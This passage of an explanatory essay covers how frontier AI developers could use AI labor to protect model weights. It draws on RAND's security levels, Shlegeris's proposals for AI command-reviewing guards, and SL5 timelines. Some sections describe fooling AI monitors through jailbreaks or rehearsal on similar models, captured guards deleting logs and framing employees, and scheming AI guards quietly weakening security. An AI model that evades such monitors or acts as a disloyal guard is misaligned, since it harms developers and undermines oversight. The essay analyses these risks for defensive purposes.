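# Using AI labor to secure frontier developers' model weights and infrastructure

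## What developers must protect, and from whom

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. These models are stored as files, and an intelligence service that copied a leading model's files could run it on its own machines. Until recently, human security staff were responsible for preventing this. Developers now also have AI systems that write software, look for flaws in it and read logs, and a company with enough chips can run a great many of them at once. One proposal for preventing hostile states from stealing models is to use these AI systems to guard the model files.

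How far that could work depends a good deal on the attacker. Attackers range from hobbyists working over a weekend to agencies that can spend a billion dollars on a single operation.

### Weights, insights and infrastructure

A large language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds to them in a long series of steps, using other numbers called model weights. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. The weights contain what the model has learned, and those of a leading model already filled terabytes of storage in 2024.

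A thief who copies a model's weights has nearly everything needed to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research institute RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of producing text with a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. These prices are two years old, but the argument depends only on the gap between them. The thief also has to know the model's architecture, the order and shape of its calculations, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

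The developer also can't enforce its safeguards on a stolen copy, as Sella Nevo, first author of the RAND study, explained in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A developer can monitor what customers ask of a model on its own servers, but not what people ask of a copy running elsewhere. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can undo that training with fine-tuning, a short round of further training. No one can recall a leaked file. According to RAND, at least one of the leading models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked permanently by 2024.

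Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind the models, are harder to protect than weights because they are scattered across code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that some could leak in a casual conversation at a party. Weights are bulkier, and very few employees ever need to read the whole file. RAND started with weights partly because they are very valuable and a developer has a fair chance of defending them.

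Developers must also protect their computing infrastructure (chips, servers, the network between them, and the buildings), even though it can't be smuggled away as weights can. An attacker inside a data center can wait for the weights to appear in readable form in a chip's memory, as they ordinarily do while the model runs. The attacker can also commit sabotage by corrupting a training run or shutting machines down. RAND's 2024 study covers only theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), covers both theft and sabotage, and extends protection to research software and to the data that goes into and comes out of a model.

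### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attack vectors that could let an attacker reach the weights or get a step closer to them. It included a vector if there was evidence of its use against a real system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

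The list has nine categories, but its entries can also be sorted by the kind of work they involve. Fifteen are ordinary digital security problems, such as an attacker running unauthorized code on the developer's machines, using a stolen password, or finding a forgotten second copy of the weights on a badly protected server. Five are specific to AI, including distillation, in which the attacker trains another model on the target's outputs. Three go through suppliers, and three rely on unusual access to data, such as wiretaps or side channels, which are physical traces like power use that reveal what a computer is calculating. Seven involve physical access to a building or device, with methods ranging from a doctored USB cable (on sale for $180) to an armed break-in. The last five target people, through bribery, extortion, or getting a candidate hired.

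These are separate routes to the same file, and defending one does not protect the others. A developer with flawless code still loses its weights if an engineer with full access sells them. This matters for AI labor because its most obvious use is on software. The figure of fifteen out of 38 shows that perfect software would still leave a patient attacker many other routes to try, though it does not measure the share of the risk, because attackers use some routes far more than others.

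Nevo's account of the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, shows that an organization's own diligence may do little to protect it. The attackers, by most estimates a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the update mechanism of a widely used software product. Some 18,000 organizations installed the tampered updates. The attackers then selected more than 200 of those organizations, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and worked inside their networks for about 14 months before anyone noticed.

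### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers by what they can bring to a single operation, regardless of whom they work for, and calls this scale operational capacity (OC1 to OC5). Each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) at which a system should withstand attackers of that class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the attacker definitions in full. The table summarizes them and gives one example attacker and one of RAND's protective measures for each level.

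| Level | Size of the operation | An attacker in this class | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | Logins need a second proof of identity besides the password |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Weights sit only on servers, never on laptops |
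| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | A criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the weight storage |
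| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | Weights sit on a completely isolated network |

RAND decided which measures belong at which level by having experts score every attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score reflects how likely a single operation is to succeed at that step against an average technology company with only basic security. Measures against a vector are first included at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1. RAND then adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for one or both of the state classes, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defenses against those eight.

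Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it and adds different kinds of measures. SL2 mostly requires good practice applied everywhere. At SL3, the defender has to assume that the attacker already has some unplanned access, perhaps as an employee. Nevo illustrated the risk to Rodriguez and Harris with a calculation. Suppose 50 employees can read the full weights, and a chief executive is 98 percent sure that any given one of them won't leak. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. The calculation assumes that the employees act independently, and the 98 percent is only illustrative, but it shows why SL3 relies so heavily on restricting access. From SL4 up, RAND wants hardware, not just software, to enforce the rules at critical points. It also asks for more independent layers of defense as the levels rise, with two at SL3, four at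 SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one unexpected hole doesn't defeat the whole defense.

State-level attackers have advantages besides money. States can give their hackers legal cover, tap communications networks, and stockpile zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. A criminal group has to find or buy zero-days. According to Nevo, China requires anyone with a footprint in the country who discovers a flaw to report it to the government, which passes it to its offensive cyber units.

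The upper half of the scale is much less certain than the lower. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions about SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would already stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-class attacker. This is partly because the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, so a count of known attacks will understate what states can do. RAND's wording reflects the uncertainty, since it describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" the attacker and a system at SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

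### The distance from SL3 to SL5

The middle of the scale now has a detailed work plan. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 security controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors. RAND adapted the controls from a catalog by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and designed them for a developer to put in place step by step within six to 12 months. That schedule is RAND's estimate rather than a record of any company's experience. Still, on that schedule a developer could make protection against organized crime and insiders part of its ordinary corporate planning.

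The SL5 attacker has 1,000 people and $1 billion, compared with ten professionals and $1 million at SL3. The gap in working time is even wider than the gap in staff, because the SL5 operation also lasts longer. If "several months" means six and "years" means three, the SL3 attacker puts in five person-years and the SL5 attacker 3,000. The $1 billion covers only the operation itself, and excludes the tools, networks of agents and footholds that the state built up over decades and can reuse at little extra cost.

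Even the richest states can't often afford a billion-dollar operation. By RAND's figures, the US Department of Defense had at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and one such operation would take a noticeable share of that budget even if the cost were spread over several years. RAND therefore assumes that there are only a handful of SL5 operations at any time. SL4 operations are more common, and the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 a year. A developer has to worry about SL5 only if its weights are among the few things a great power wants most. Thiergart and colleagues assume the same attacker as RAND and think a developer will reach that point as it nears the full automation of its own AI research.

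In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected developers to need help from the national security community to reach it. One obstacle is that a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet, while its weights are safest on a network with no internet connection. The design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* suggests a possible compromise. It is a purpose-built facility for running finished models, split into strictly separate parts, with links that physically let data pass in only one direction. Its operators would have to accept fixed software and limited connectivity.

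### AI labor and the risk that binds first

AI labor is research and engineering work done by AI systems. With enough computing power, a developer can run many copies of the same system at once. Human security experts are scarcer, and those with experience of state-level attackers take years to train.

Much of what RAND asked for in 2024 consumes expert hours in great quantity. SL3 calls for people who continually watch sensitive interactions with the weights. At SL4 the developer must shrink the exposed parts of its systems until staff can review and attack-test all of them, often by hand, and must be able to find zero-days in its own software before others do. SL5 adds formal verification of key hardware, that is, a mathematical proof that a component does what its specification says. These are the tasks for which AI labor looks most promising:

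- It can review code, which means reading every program that touches the weights, trying to break it, and proposing repairs.
- It can audit hardware and suppliers, for instance by examining firmware, the software built into a device. Nevo said in 2024 that the firmware of AI chips usually went unaudited.
- It can watch for insiders by going through access logs that no human team has the time to read in full, and flagging behavior that does not fit a person's job.

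Using AI labor for security has drawbacks and limits. The chips that run a security review could be running experiments or serving customers. An AI agent that reads the code and the logs has much the same access as a trusted employee, and Thiergart and colleagues count models that turn against their developer as insider threats. Some of RAND's measures, such as guards and isolated buildings, require physical work.

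Whether developers should use their chips for security depends on what other problems they face. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of human control over AI systems) and systemic effects, such as those on jobs. These risks tend to grow as models become more capable, though at different rates. The risk that "binds first" is the one people expect to become intolerable before the others.

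Each risk becomes intolerable at some level of AI capability, which depends on the defenses in place. A developer that will not run intolerable risks has to stop at the lowest of these levels. Suppose, for illustration, that weight theft becomes intolerable once models can do a month of research unaided, and loss of control once they can do a year of it. Work on security then raises the stopping point, while work on control has no effect on it until theft is no longer the nearest limit.

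Nobody has measured these values, and the risks are not independent. Theft also makes malicious use more likely, because a stolen model has lost its safeguards. RAND's levels describe what a developer needs to stop a given attacker, but they don't specify which attackers it should be able to stop.

This raises two questions on which experts disagree. The first is whether AI labor can improve a developer's defenses as fast as state-level attackers, who will have AI labor of their own, improve their attacks. The second is whether, if weight theft is the first risk to become a limiting constraint, security should get AI labor ahead of other safety work and building the next model. Answering yes to one doesn't require answering yes to the other. If AI labor turned out to be of little use against spies and compromised suppliers, using it there would be a waste, however pressing the danger of theft.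 If it worked very well, security might need only a small share of it.

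## The view that plentiful AI labor makes security much easier

In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, makes an optimistic case for AI labor in security. He argues that people mostly worry about protecting weights in the period when AI becomes extremely capable, and that the developer will by assumption have such AI to work with by then. Companies already know of policies that would make it hard for an employee to steal weights, but they don't adopt them because the policies take too many hours of work or only move the problem to whoever does the guarding. Shlegeris thinks AI labor could remove both obstacles.

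A more common argument is that AI will harden software by finding bugs and rewriting programs in safer languages. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* says that an ideal defender could in principle leave no flaws for even an ideal attacker to use, but that many dramatic AI-enabled incidents are likely without big changes in practice. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier expects an enormous benefit from automatic repair but warns that attackers can use the same knowledge.

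Shlegeris agrees that hardening matters, but he focuses on insider threats, meaning harm people do through legitimate access. He does so partly because most outside attackers first get into a position to impersonate an insider.

### Four policies that humans can't afford

Engineers control servers largely by typing commands, and one short command can copy a folder of weights to another machine. Some companies require a second employee to approve the most sensitive commands, but no company has enough reviewers to do this for every command. Shlegeris would have an AI review each command, with its context, before it runs. Suppose an engineer repairing a crashed training job types a command that would send part of the weights to an outside server. If the AI rates the command as very suspicious, it blocks the command and alerts a colleague. If the command is only slightly odd, the AI lets it run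 and marks it for later review. Reviewers' limited attention now covers a small share of commands, and AI labor could extend review to all of them.

Having AI check engineers' commands is already cheap, judging by a small experiment. For *aegish* (2026), a five-week course project, Bergman built a prototype command line that asks a language model about each command, and tested nine models on 676 harmful and 496 harmless commands. Four of the nine blocked more than 95 percent of the harmful commands, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, blocked 97.8 percent. Every model let through at least 96.8 percent of the harmless commands, counting those it allowed with a warning. Larger models did no better. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked only 92 percent of the harmful commands, partly because safety filters returned blank answers to some of them. The models cost between $0.59 and $12.89 per 1,000 commands,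 so checking an engineer who types 500 commands a day would cost between about 30 cents and $6.50 a day. But the harmful commands came from a public catalog of known tricks, and a trained spy would write something less recognizable.

Since a clever enough command might get past any reader, Shlegeris also suggests taking the command line away from people, which he calls trust displacement. When a disk fills up on a server that holds weights, an administrator ordinarily logs in with full powers over the machine and makes room. Under trust displacement, the administrator asks an AI, in English, to free up some space, and the AI does the work with access that no employee has. The hope is that a spy will find it much harder to hide an attack in a plain request than in a line of code. The bottleneck here is trust, because somebody must have full access, and anyone the company appoints to guard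 that access must also be watched.

A security practitioner who commented on the essay thought this could be particularly powerful. Some companies already have a version without AI, in which staff can take only the actions on a list approved by engineers. Companies do this only for especially sensitive or dangerous work because writing the list takes people who know the system very well, but AI labor would make writing it cheaper.

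Ordinary software may provide some of the security improvement. In Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* (October 2025), Shlegeris described a commercial service that lets customers train models without holding the weights. The customer sends examples and a formula for scoring the model's output. The service runs the model on its own servers, works out how to adjust a small add-on to the weights, and returns results. Shlegeris guessed that 90 percent of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier developers work on machines with access to the weights. He thinks a similar internal service could let most research continue without that access, with the main exception being the study of models' inner workings. In Nevo's illustration, cutting the number of people with access from 50 to five would raise the chance of no leak from about 36 percent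 to about 90 percent.

Shlegeris's third policy extends the same restraint to every program and account. The standard advice is to give each only the access its job requires, but companies follow it loosely because it is tedious. For example, a script that counts every night how many chips each team used needs only to read one folder and write one file, but a busy engineer will run it from an account that can open almost anything. Specifying exact permissions might take 100 lines, and then several rounds of running the script, watching it fail and working out which permission is missing. SELinux, a set of security tools for Linux servers, already allows this degree of control, but according to Shlegeris almost nobody outside the military uses it because it is so annoying to configure. An AI could get through the rounds quickly, so setup time and patience would no longer be the bottleneck.

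The practitioner was less hopeful about access management. Doing it well means working out how people could do their jobs with fewer privileges, and people dislike changing how they work, especially if the change adds steps. AI can't supply the change in culture this requires, and employees at a fast-moving AI company may threaten to leave for a competitor. The practitioner saw one way around this, which is to make the AI route quicker or more reliable than the old one, so that staff choose it for convenience.

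When AI agents do most of the work, staff resistance to security restrictions may matter less. In Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* (July 2025), Shlegeris noted that agents could work under fine-grained permissions with little difficulty. But he also thought companies might isolate agents less than human researchers, who work in separate software environments. This separation wastes some computing power but stops researchers from breaking each other's work. To get more out of its chips, a company might put many agents on one server, or even in one user account, which would make it much harder to track what passes between them. He was unsure how this would turn out.

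The last of the four policies is to investigate every anomaly. Suppose a server that normally sends out almost nothing sends two gigabytes to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning. Software can raise the alert, but someone then has to find out which program sent the data, who started it and what its code does, and the cause may be a badly scheduled backup. Analysts' time limits how many alerts can be investigated this way, and AI labor could trace every one to its cause. But the AI can only work from what the company records. The practitioner pointed out that many organizations don't monitor DNS traffic (the lookups that turn internet names into addresses) because the logs are so large, and that an insider who knows the company is watching one command tool can use another.

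### How sure Shlegeris is

Shlegeris wrote that he was "very unsure" whether these techniques would radically reduce computer security risk overall. He is more confident in the narrower claim that, given a powerful AI that understands the company's network very well, it should be possible to drastically reduce the risk of insiders exfiltrating large amounts of data. He considers it plausible that security would turn out to be fairly simple if developers made it a priority, but he doesn't claim an airtight case that SL5 would become trivial. The argument assumes that the AI guards are not working against the company.

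In 2024 Shlegeris said developers weren't planning measures of this kind, though they might manage them quickly once they had powerful AI. At least one developer now has such a plan. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated in October 2026, sets a target of January 1, 2027 for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central records of all its critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. These measures resemble the first and last of Shlegeris's policies. The plan is still a target, and Anthropic has not shown that the system catches anyone.

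### Tricking the AI that watches

AI guards introduce a new weakness, because an attacker may be able to persuade them to ignore an attack. Shlegeris calls jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its rules, a crucial problem. Better training may reduce them, and a second program might detect when one has worked. The company can also keep the attacker's text away from the guard. For example, an AI investigating unusual network traffic can work without seeing any text that the suspicious program could have chosen.

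His main reply is that a spy gets few attempts. Even if the hundredth attack would have worked, the company is safe if it catches and fires the spy during the first. This is a good reply. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 1 percent chance of fooling the guard. An attacker who can try 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, while a spy who loses the job after one failure has a 1 percent chance. But the company has to notice the failures and trace them to the right person. If it does so only one time in ten, and the spy otherwise keeps trying, the spy's overall chance rises to about 9 percent.

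The reply also assumes that a spy learns mainly by attacking the real system. Shlegeris conceded in the essay that spies can study public models after work, or have their state do it for them. *What's worse, spies or schemers?* (Redwood Research, July 2025), which he wrote with Julian Stastny, adds that spies can meet and plan outside the office, and can experiment through any access the company sells to the public. A spy who has practiced many times on a similar model may make a very good first attempt on the real one.

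Automation has made it faster to rehearse attacks on AI safeguards. Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the people who had entered its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways past the filters that block help with biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 pairings and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. These filters judge conversations rather than commands, and Anthropic was attacking its own product, but the comparison still suggests that anyone who can practice freely against a copy of the guard model, or something close to it, can now find its weak points in days. A developer can make this harder by guarding its network with a model it doesn't sell and keeping that model's instructions secret. It also has to keep the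 model's weights away from its own researchers, who, as Shlegeris warned in his piece on the training service, could otherwise practice on the model that monitors them.

The reply is weaker against a remote attacker, for a reason Shlegeris himself has given. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025), he separated two kinds of security work. Companies keep outsiders out mostly with fixed rules in software, which have to work whatever a user types, because there are many users and they can keep trying. Companies control insiders with review and approval, which can be imperfect because the company can fire an insider or have them arrested. An AI that reads commands is a form of review and approval, but a foreign hacker with an engineer's stolen login can try to get past it without risking a job or, in most cases, arrest. One commenter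 on the piece thought the most damaging outside attacks are the ones that steal an insider's credentials, which fits Shlegeris's own remark that most outsiders first impersonate someone inside.

With each failure, the hacker loses something, perhaps the login or a zero-day, and the developer learns that it is under attack. But a state that has ten stolen logins and loses one per failure still has nearly a 10 percent chance in the example above, compared with the employee's 1 percent, and an SL5 operation has years to collect more. The developer would benefit from catching an attacker early only if it treated one caught login as the start of a campaign and changed its defenses before the next attempt.

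The four policies differ in how much they depend on the guard's judgment. Once an AI has written tight permissions and someone has checked them, the operating system enforces them without further judgment. The same is true of a training service that never hands out weights. Attackers can still look for bugs in this software, but they can't get past it with persuasive text. Rehearsal instead threatens the AIs that read commands, investigate alerts or carry out requests, because they have to make a judgment each time.

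### Capturing the AI that watches

A longer critique in the comments on Shlegeris's essay argued that the more a company hands over to AI guards, the more an attacker gains by compromising them. State hackers already target system administrators for the same reason. A compromised guard could delete logs, invent evidence and accuse the employee who noticed something wrong of being the traitor. The commenter also doubted that AI labor could design a solution to this problem. A developer can test whether a new model is smarter than the last one, but a security design has to withstand every attack, including attacks none of its AI designers thought of.

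The damage a captured guard could do depends on its powers. An AI that screens commands must be able to read and block them, but it doesn't need to edit the logs. Commenters on Shlegeris's 2025 piece said large companies already separate these powers, so that the administrators who run most systems can't alter the records of what they did. A developer could apply the same rule to its AI guards. This is harder with trust displacement, which is meant to give the AI access that no human has, because whoever captures the AI gets all of that access at once.

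Shlegeris and Stastny also asked what happens if the guard is disloyal from the start. They suggested regular sting operations, with the company posing as a spy to see whether the AI cooperates, and thought these would make active collusion between spies and AIs very hard. They were less sure about an AI that quietly weakens the company's security in general. They wrote that heavy use of AIs the company can't trust might remove the risk from spies altogether "in exchange for huge amounts of risk from scheming."

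## The view that slow physical and human work sets the pace

Shlegeris's four policies all consist of work at a keyboard, which AI labor can do quickly and in bulk. But SL5 also calls for walls that block radio waves, chips with protections built into the silicon, and background checks that a foreign intelligence service would struggle to fool. People who stress these requirements mostly agree that AI will speed up a lot of security work, but they argue that the rest takes years anyway. On their view, a developer that waits for AI labor before starting will finish too late.

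### A standard for work that has to start early

Thiergart and colleagues make this case in the most detail in their draft SL5 standard. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that has brought together government specialists, data center operators and security engineers from frontier developers since March 2025. They thank OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic for contributions, but note that contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

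The draft covers only requirements with long lead times, meaning those that take a long time to put in place after a company decides on them. The task force began with construction, hardware procurement and the training of specialist teams because a company can't add these on short notice. SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards, but the task force left those for later versions.

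The task force wants to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a developer adopt it within six months of choosing to. It isn't asking developers to run at SL5 today. For example, a developer might construct a shielded building and order suitable chips in 2027, keep working much as before, and move its best model inside only when a great power is likely to want it badly enough to try to steal it. The developer would pay for the preparation early but delay the daily inconvenience of working on a network with no outside connections.

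This timetable may still be too slow. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) thought the industry needed to rebuild its infrastructure within one to two years and guessed that it was already about three years late. The task force judged that, on the default path, SL5 would probably not arrive before AI systems could automate AI research, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a project description by the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that housed it. Anthropic now considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could do the work of large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speed it up. If that early date proves right, a developer could need SL5 a year or two before the task force expects anyone to have it.

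### Buildings, chips and background checks

A well-equipped spy can exploit side channels, such as a computer's radio waves and power use, from a distance. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore put every machine on the SL5 network, including those in remote offices, inside a zone that meets the construction rules of US intelligence agencies. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a barrier that stays unbroken where pipes, air ducts and cables pass through. The draft bans windows except where safety codes require them. Machines that handle the weights also go into racks that weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

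An AI could help draw up plans for such a building, but crews still have to build it. Adding a continuous shield to a finished hall full of running servers would be much harder than including it from the start. Most data centers will probably lack this protection, since current standards rarely recommend enough of it outside classified sites, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). Local politics can cause further delay. Some US states and localities are imposing moratoriums on new data centers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, from the law firm Wiley.

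Builders also need specifications, and nobody has settled them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts, found no security standard specifically for AI data centers and recommended writing one in phases. That work has begun, and NIST's *AIDC Security Workshop Agenda* (2026) lists talks on both the SL5 draft and RAND's SL3 standard at a meeting in July. NIST also took comments on its own draft framework until September 25. Thiergart and colleagues still don't know how much shielding the racks need, or whether the most sensitive systems need their own racks, rooms or buildings. If less shielding or separation is enough, developers may be able to convert more of their existing buildings.

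The deadline for chips comes earlier, because a company that wants a new security feature in the silicon has to ask for it well before tapeout, when the designers send the finished design to the factory. One feature in the draft lets an AI chip block the server it is plugged into from reading its memory, so an attacker who takes over the server still can't read the weights. The draft also requires a root of trust in each chip, a small component that all the machine's other checks depend on. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a secure area in the server's main processor, so the AI chip did not control it alone. Commercial chip makers also don't design their protections to resist physical attacks.

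The developer's AI labor can't fix this after the chip has shipped. Even before tapeout, the developer needs the chip maker's cooperation, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers have less leverage because few companies make the key AI hardware. Thiergart and colleagues say that such features take years to develop and that they don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

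They suggest a way to solve one problem without the chip maker. An attacker who controls the server might combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. New firmware in the chip could enforce an approved order of operations. The developer could instead merge many small operations into larger programs, prove that none of them leaks the weights, and run only those programs. This would make the problem one of software, where AI labor might help a great deal, but it wouldn't stop someone from opening the chip.

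Vetting staff depends on powers that a private company doesn't have. Under the draft, the company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest level may enter the shielded zones without an escort. Candidates fill in a form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews candidates and their references, and at the highest level it rescreens staff every 13 months. An AI could compare a candidate's answers with public records overnight, but it couldn't consult records that only the government may see. Thiergart and colleagues think adequate vetting may require classified contracts, an arrangement to share information, or a new law.

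Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that the existing clearance system is too slow for the AI industry, and that developers couldn't replace the many technical staff who aren't US citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points to an alternative. Firms in other industries that handle export-controlled technology already have formal plans for managing what foreign employees can access, and AI developers could adapt them. These plans would help a company decide who gets access to what, but they wouldn't identify employees whom a foreign state has recruited. AI labor has more to offer in monitoring people after they are hired, which is a separate problem.

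### What faster labor does to the schedule

How much time AI saves depends on how the tasks fit together. Take an invented security program that lasts 36 months, with each task starting when the last one ends. Suppose AI can do 60 percent of it, or 21.6 months' worth, at ten times human speed, and the remaining 14.4 months can't go any faster. The automatable part shrinks to about 2.2 months, so the whole program takes about 16.6 months:

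36 × (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 10) ≈ 16.6

The developer has saved more than half the time. But even an AI that worked instantly couldn't bring the program below 14.4 months. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than two months, while raising the automatable share from 60 to 80 percent would save about six and a half.

In a real program many tasks run at once, and the longest one sets the finish date. Suppose the chip takes 36 months, the building 30, the vetting program 24 and the software 18, and all four start together. If AI cuts the software to two months, the developer still waits 36 months for the chip. AI may have made the software cheaper or better, but the developer doesn't reach SL5 any sooner.

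The starting date also matters. In the first example, a developer could have people do the 14.4 months of slow work before powerful AI arrives, as long as none of it depends on the automatable work. The AI could then finish the rest in 2.2 months, well within the task force's six-month window. A developer that started only when the AI arrived would need 16.6 months from then.

These numbers are invented. Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how long each of their requirements takes or what share of the work AI could do, so nobody can yet put real values into the formula.

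### What people should do before AI can help

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, reached a similar practical conclusion. He thinks strong security isn't necessary yet, but that a developer can't just switch to SL5 once it is, because getting there in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. He also expects AI to dramatically speed up some kinds of security work before strong security is needed. So he suggests that people should perhaps now do the work AI won't speed up much, along with work that makes later security projects automatable. He says he is passing on impressions from conversations with security people.

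The first kind of work includes choosing sites, negotiating with chip makers and asking the government for vetting powers. Stein-Perlman gives no examples of the second kind, but it would include keeping complete logs for an AI guard to search. It would also include moving researchers onto a service that never releases the weights, because the AI would then have far fewer routes to watch. In the formula, this preparation raises the automatable share, and doing that saved more time in the example than using a faster AI.

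Following his advice would take experts' time in 2026 away from fixing holes that attackers can use that year. A developer that builds to the first draft of a standard may also have to rebuild when the standard changes. In May 2026, Anthropic pushed back the first phase of a project on extreme security from May to September. It moved the people and resources to a broad effort to harden its existing systems, which it judged would do more for safety in the meantime. So even a company with plenty of AI labor had to choose between security projects. Anthropic doesn't say whether it was short of specialists, management attention or computing power.

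Stein-Perlman accepts the cost because he thinks theft would leave a developer little room to be careful. He is considering AI that helps a developer as much as if its employees worked ten times faster. (He thinks this would only triple the speed of AI progress, because computing power matters more than labor.) If rivals can steal such a model as soon as it exists, a developer that slows down for safety will fall behind. He expects developers would say they need SL5 by that stage if they could ignore competition, but he didn't think they were on track for it.

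### Whether AI can shorten the slow parts

One reply is that slow tasks include parts that can be done faster. Before a building goes up, people compare sites, draw plans, check them against regulations and negotiate with suppliers. Chip design includes long stretches of writing and testing code, and a background check is partly reading. If AI does this desk work quickly, the 40 percent that seemed fixed gets smaller.

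Suppose design takes 12 of the chip's 36 months in the parallel example, and AI does it ten times faster. The chip is then ready in about 25 months, but the building still takes 30, so the developer gains six months rather than eleven. To gain more, it has to shorten the building work too, and then the vetting. AI has to help with every long task because the project can't finish before the slowest one does.

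The best evidence on the developers' side is indirect. Anthropic began its extreme-security project in April 2026. By October it had prototyped how its key workflows and infrastructure would look under extreme security, and had examined which systems would take longest to change before it could operate on an isolated network. So a developer can do a good deal of the planning in about half a year. But Anthropic doesn't say how much of that work its AI systems did or how long people would have taken without them, so we can infer little about how much AI sped up the work.

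RAND said in August 2026 that developers could build its secure data centers for running finished models "today with proven technologies." If so, at least one kind of SL5 facility doesn't have to wait for a new generation of chips, which is a different reason to doubt the slow timetable. The data center still takes time to build, though, and its fixed software suits a model in service better than the research that Thiergart and colleagues mainly want to protect, where the code changes every day.

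Governments could also remove some of the delay without any help from AI. Thiergart suggested rewarding developers that reach a given security level with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. A government can't shorten the time concrete needs to set, but it can shorten an official queue that holds up a permit for a year. AI labor can fill in the permit forms, but officials still have to make the decision.

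### A national sprint

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which Sella Nevo wrote after the 2024 RAND study, proposes a two- to three-year US government program to help developers reach SL5. The White House would coordinate the program, which would cover software, hardware, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. Like the task force, Nevo wants to give developers the option of SL5 without requiring them to use it at once. He argues that preparing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress.

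AI labor could plausibly do much of the software work, including auditing the code that AI companies depend on, rewriting weak components and proving others correct. Most of the remaining work depends on institutions. Nevo proposes that the government license its own anti-tamper technology to chip makers and screen AI staff under updated laws, with the nuclear power industry as a precedent. He also proposes that the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, using zero-days and physical break-ins that commercial testers can't match.

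Nevo proposes developing the facilities in stages, starting with a feasibility study that would check whether existing sites could be converted. Small prototypes would then run finished models but not train new ones, and could also be used in an emergency to secure a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale SL5 data centers would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. Without waiting for the government, the SL5 Task Force has announced plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with frontier developers in 2026, according to its page for the MATS research training program, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*.

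Nevo also sees a reason attackers might benefit from AI sooner than defenders. An attacker can try a new tool the day it appears, but a company has to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate its rollout before using it on a critical system. These steps are slow human work too, even when the tool is pure software.

### Why a developer might not do it alone

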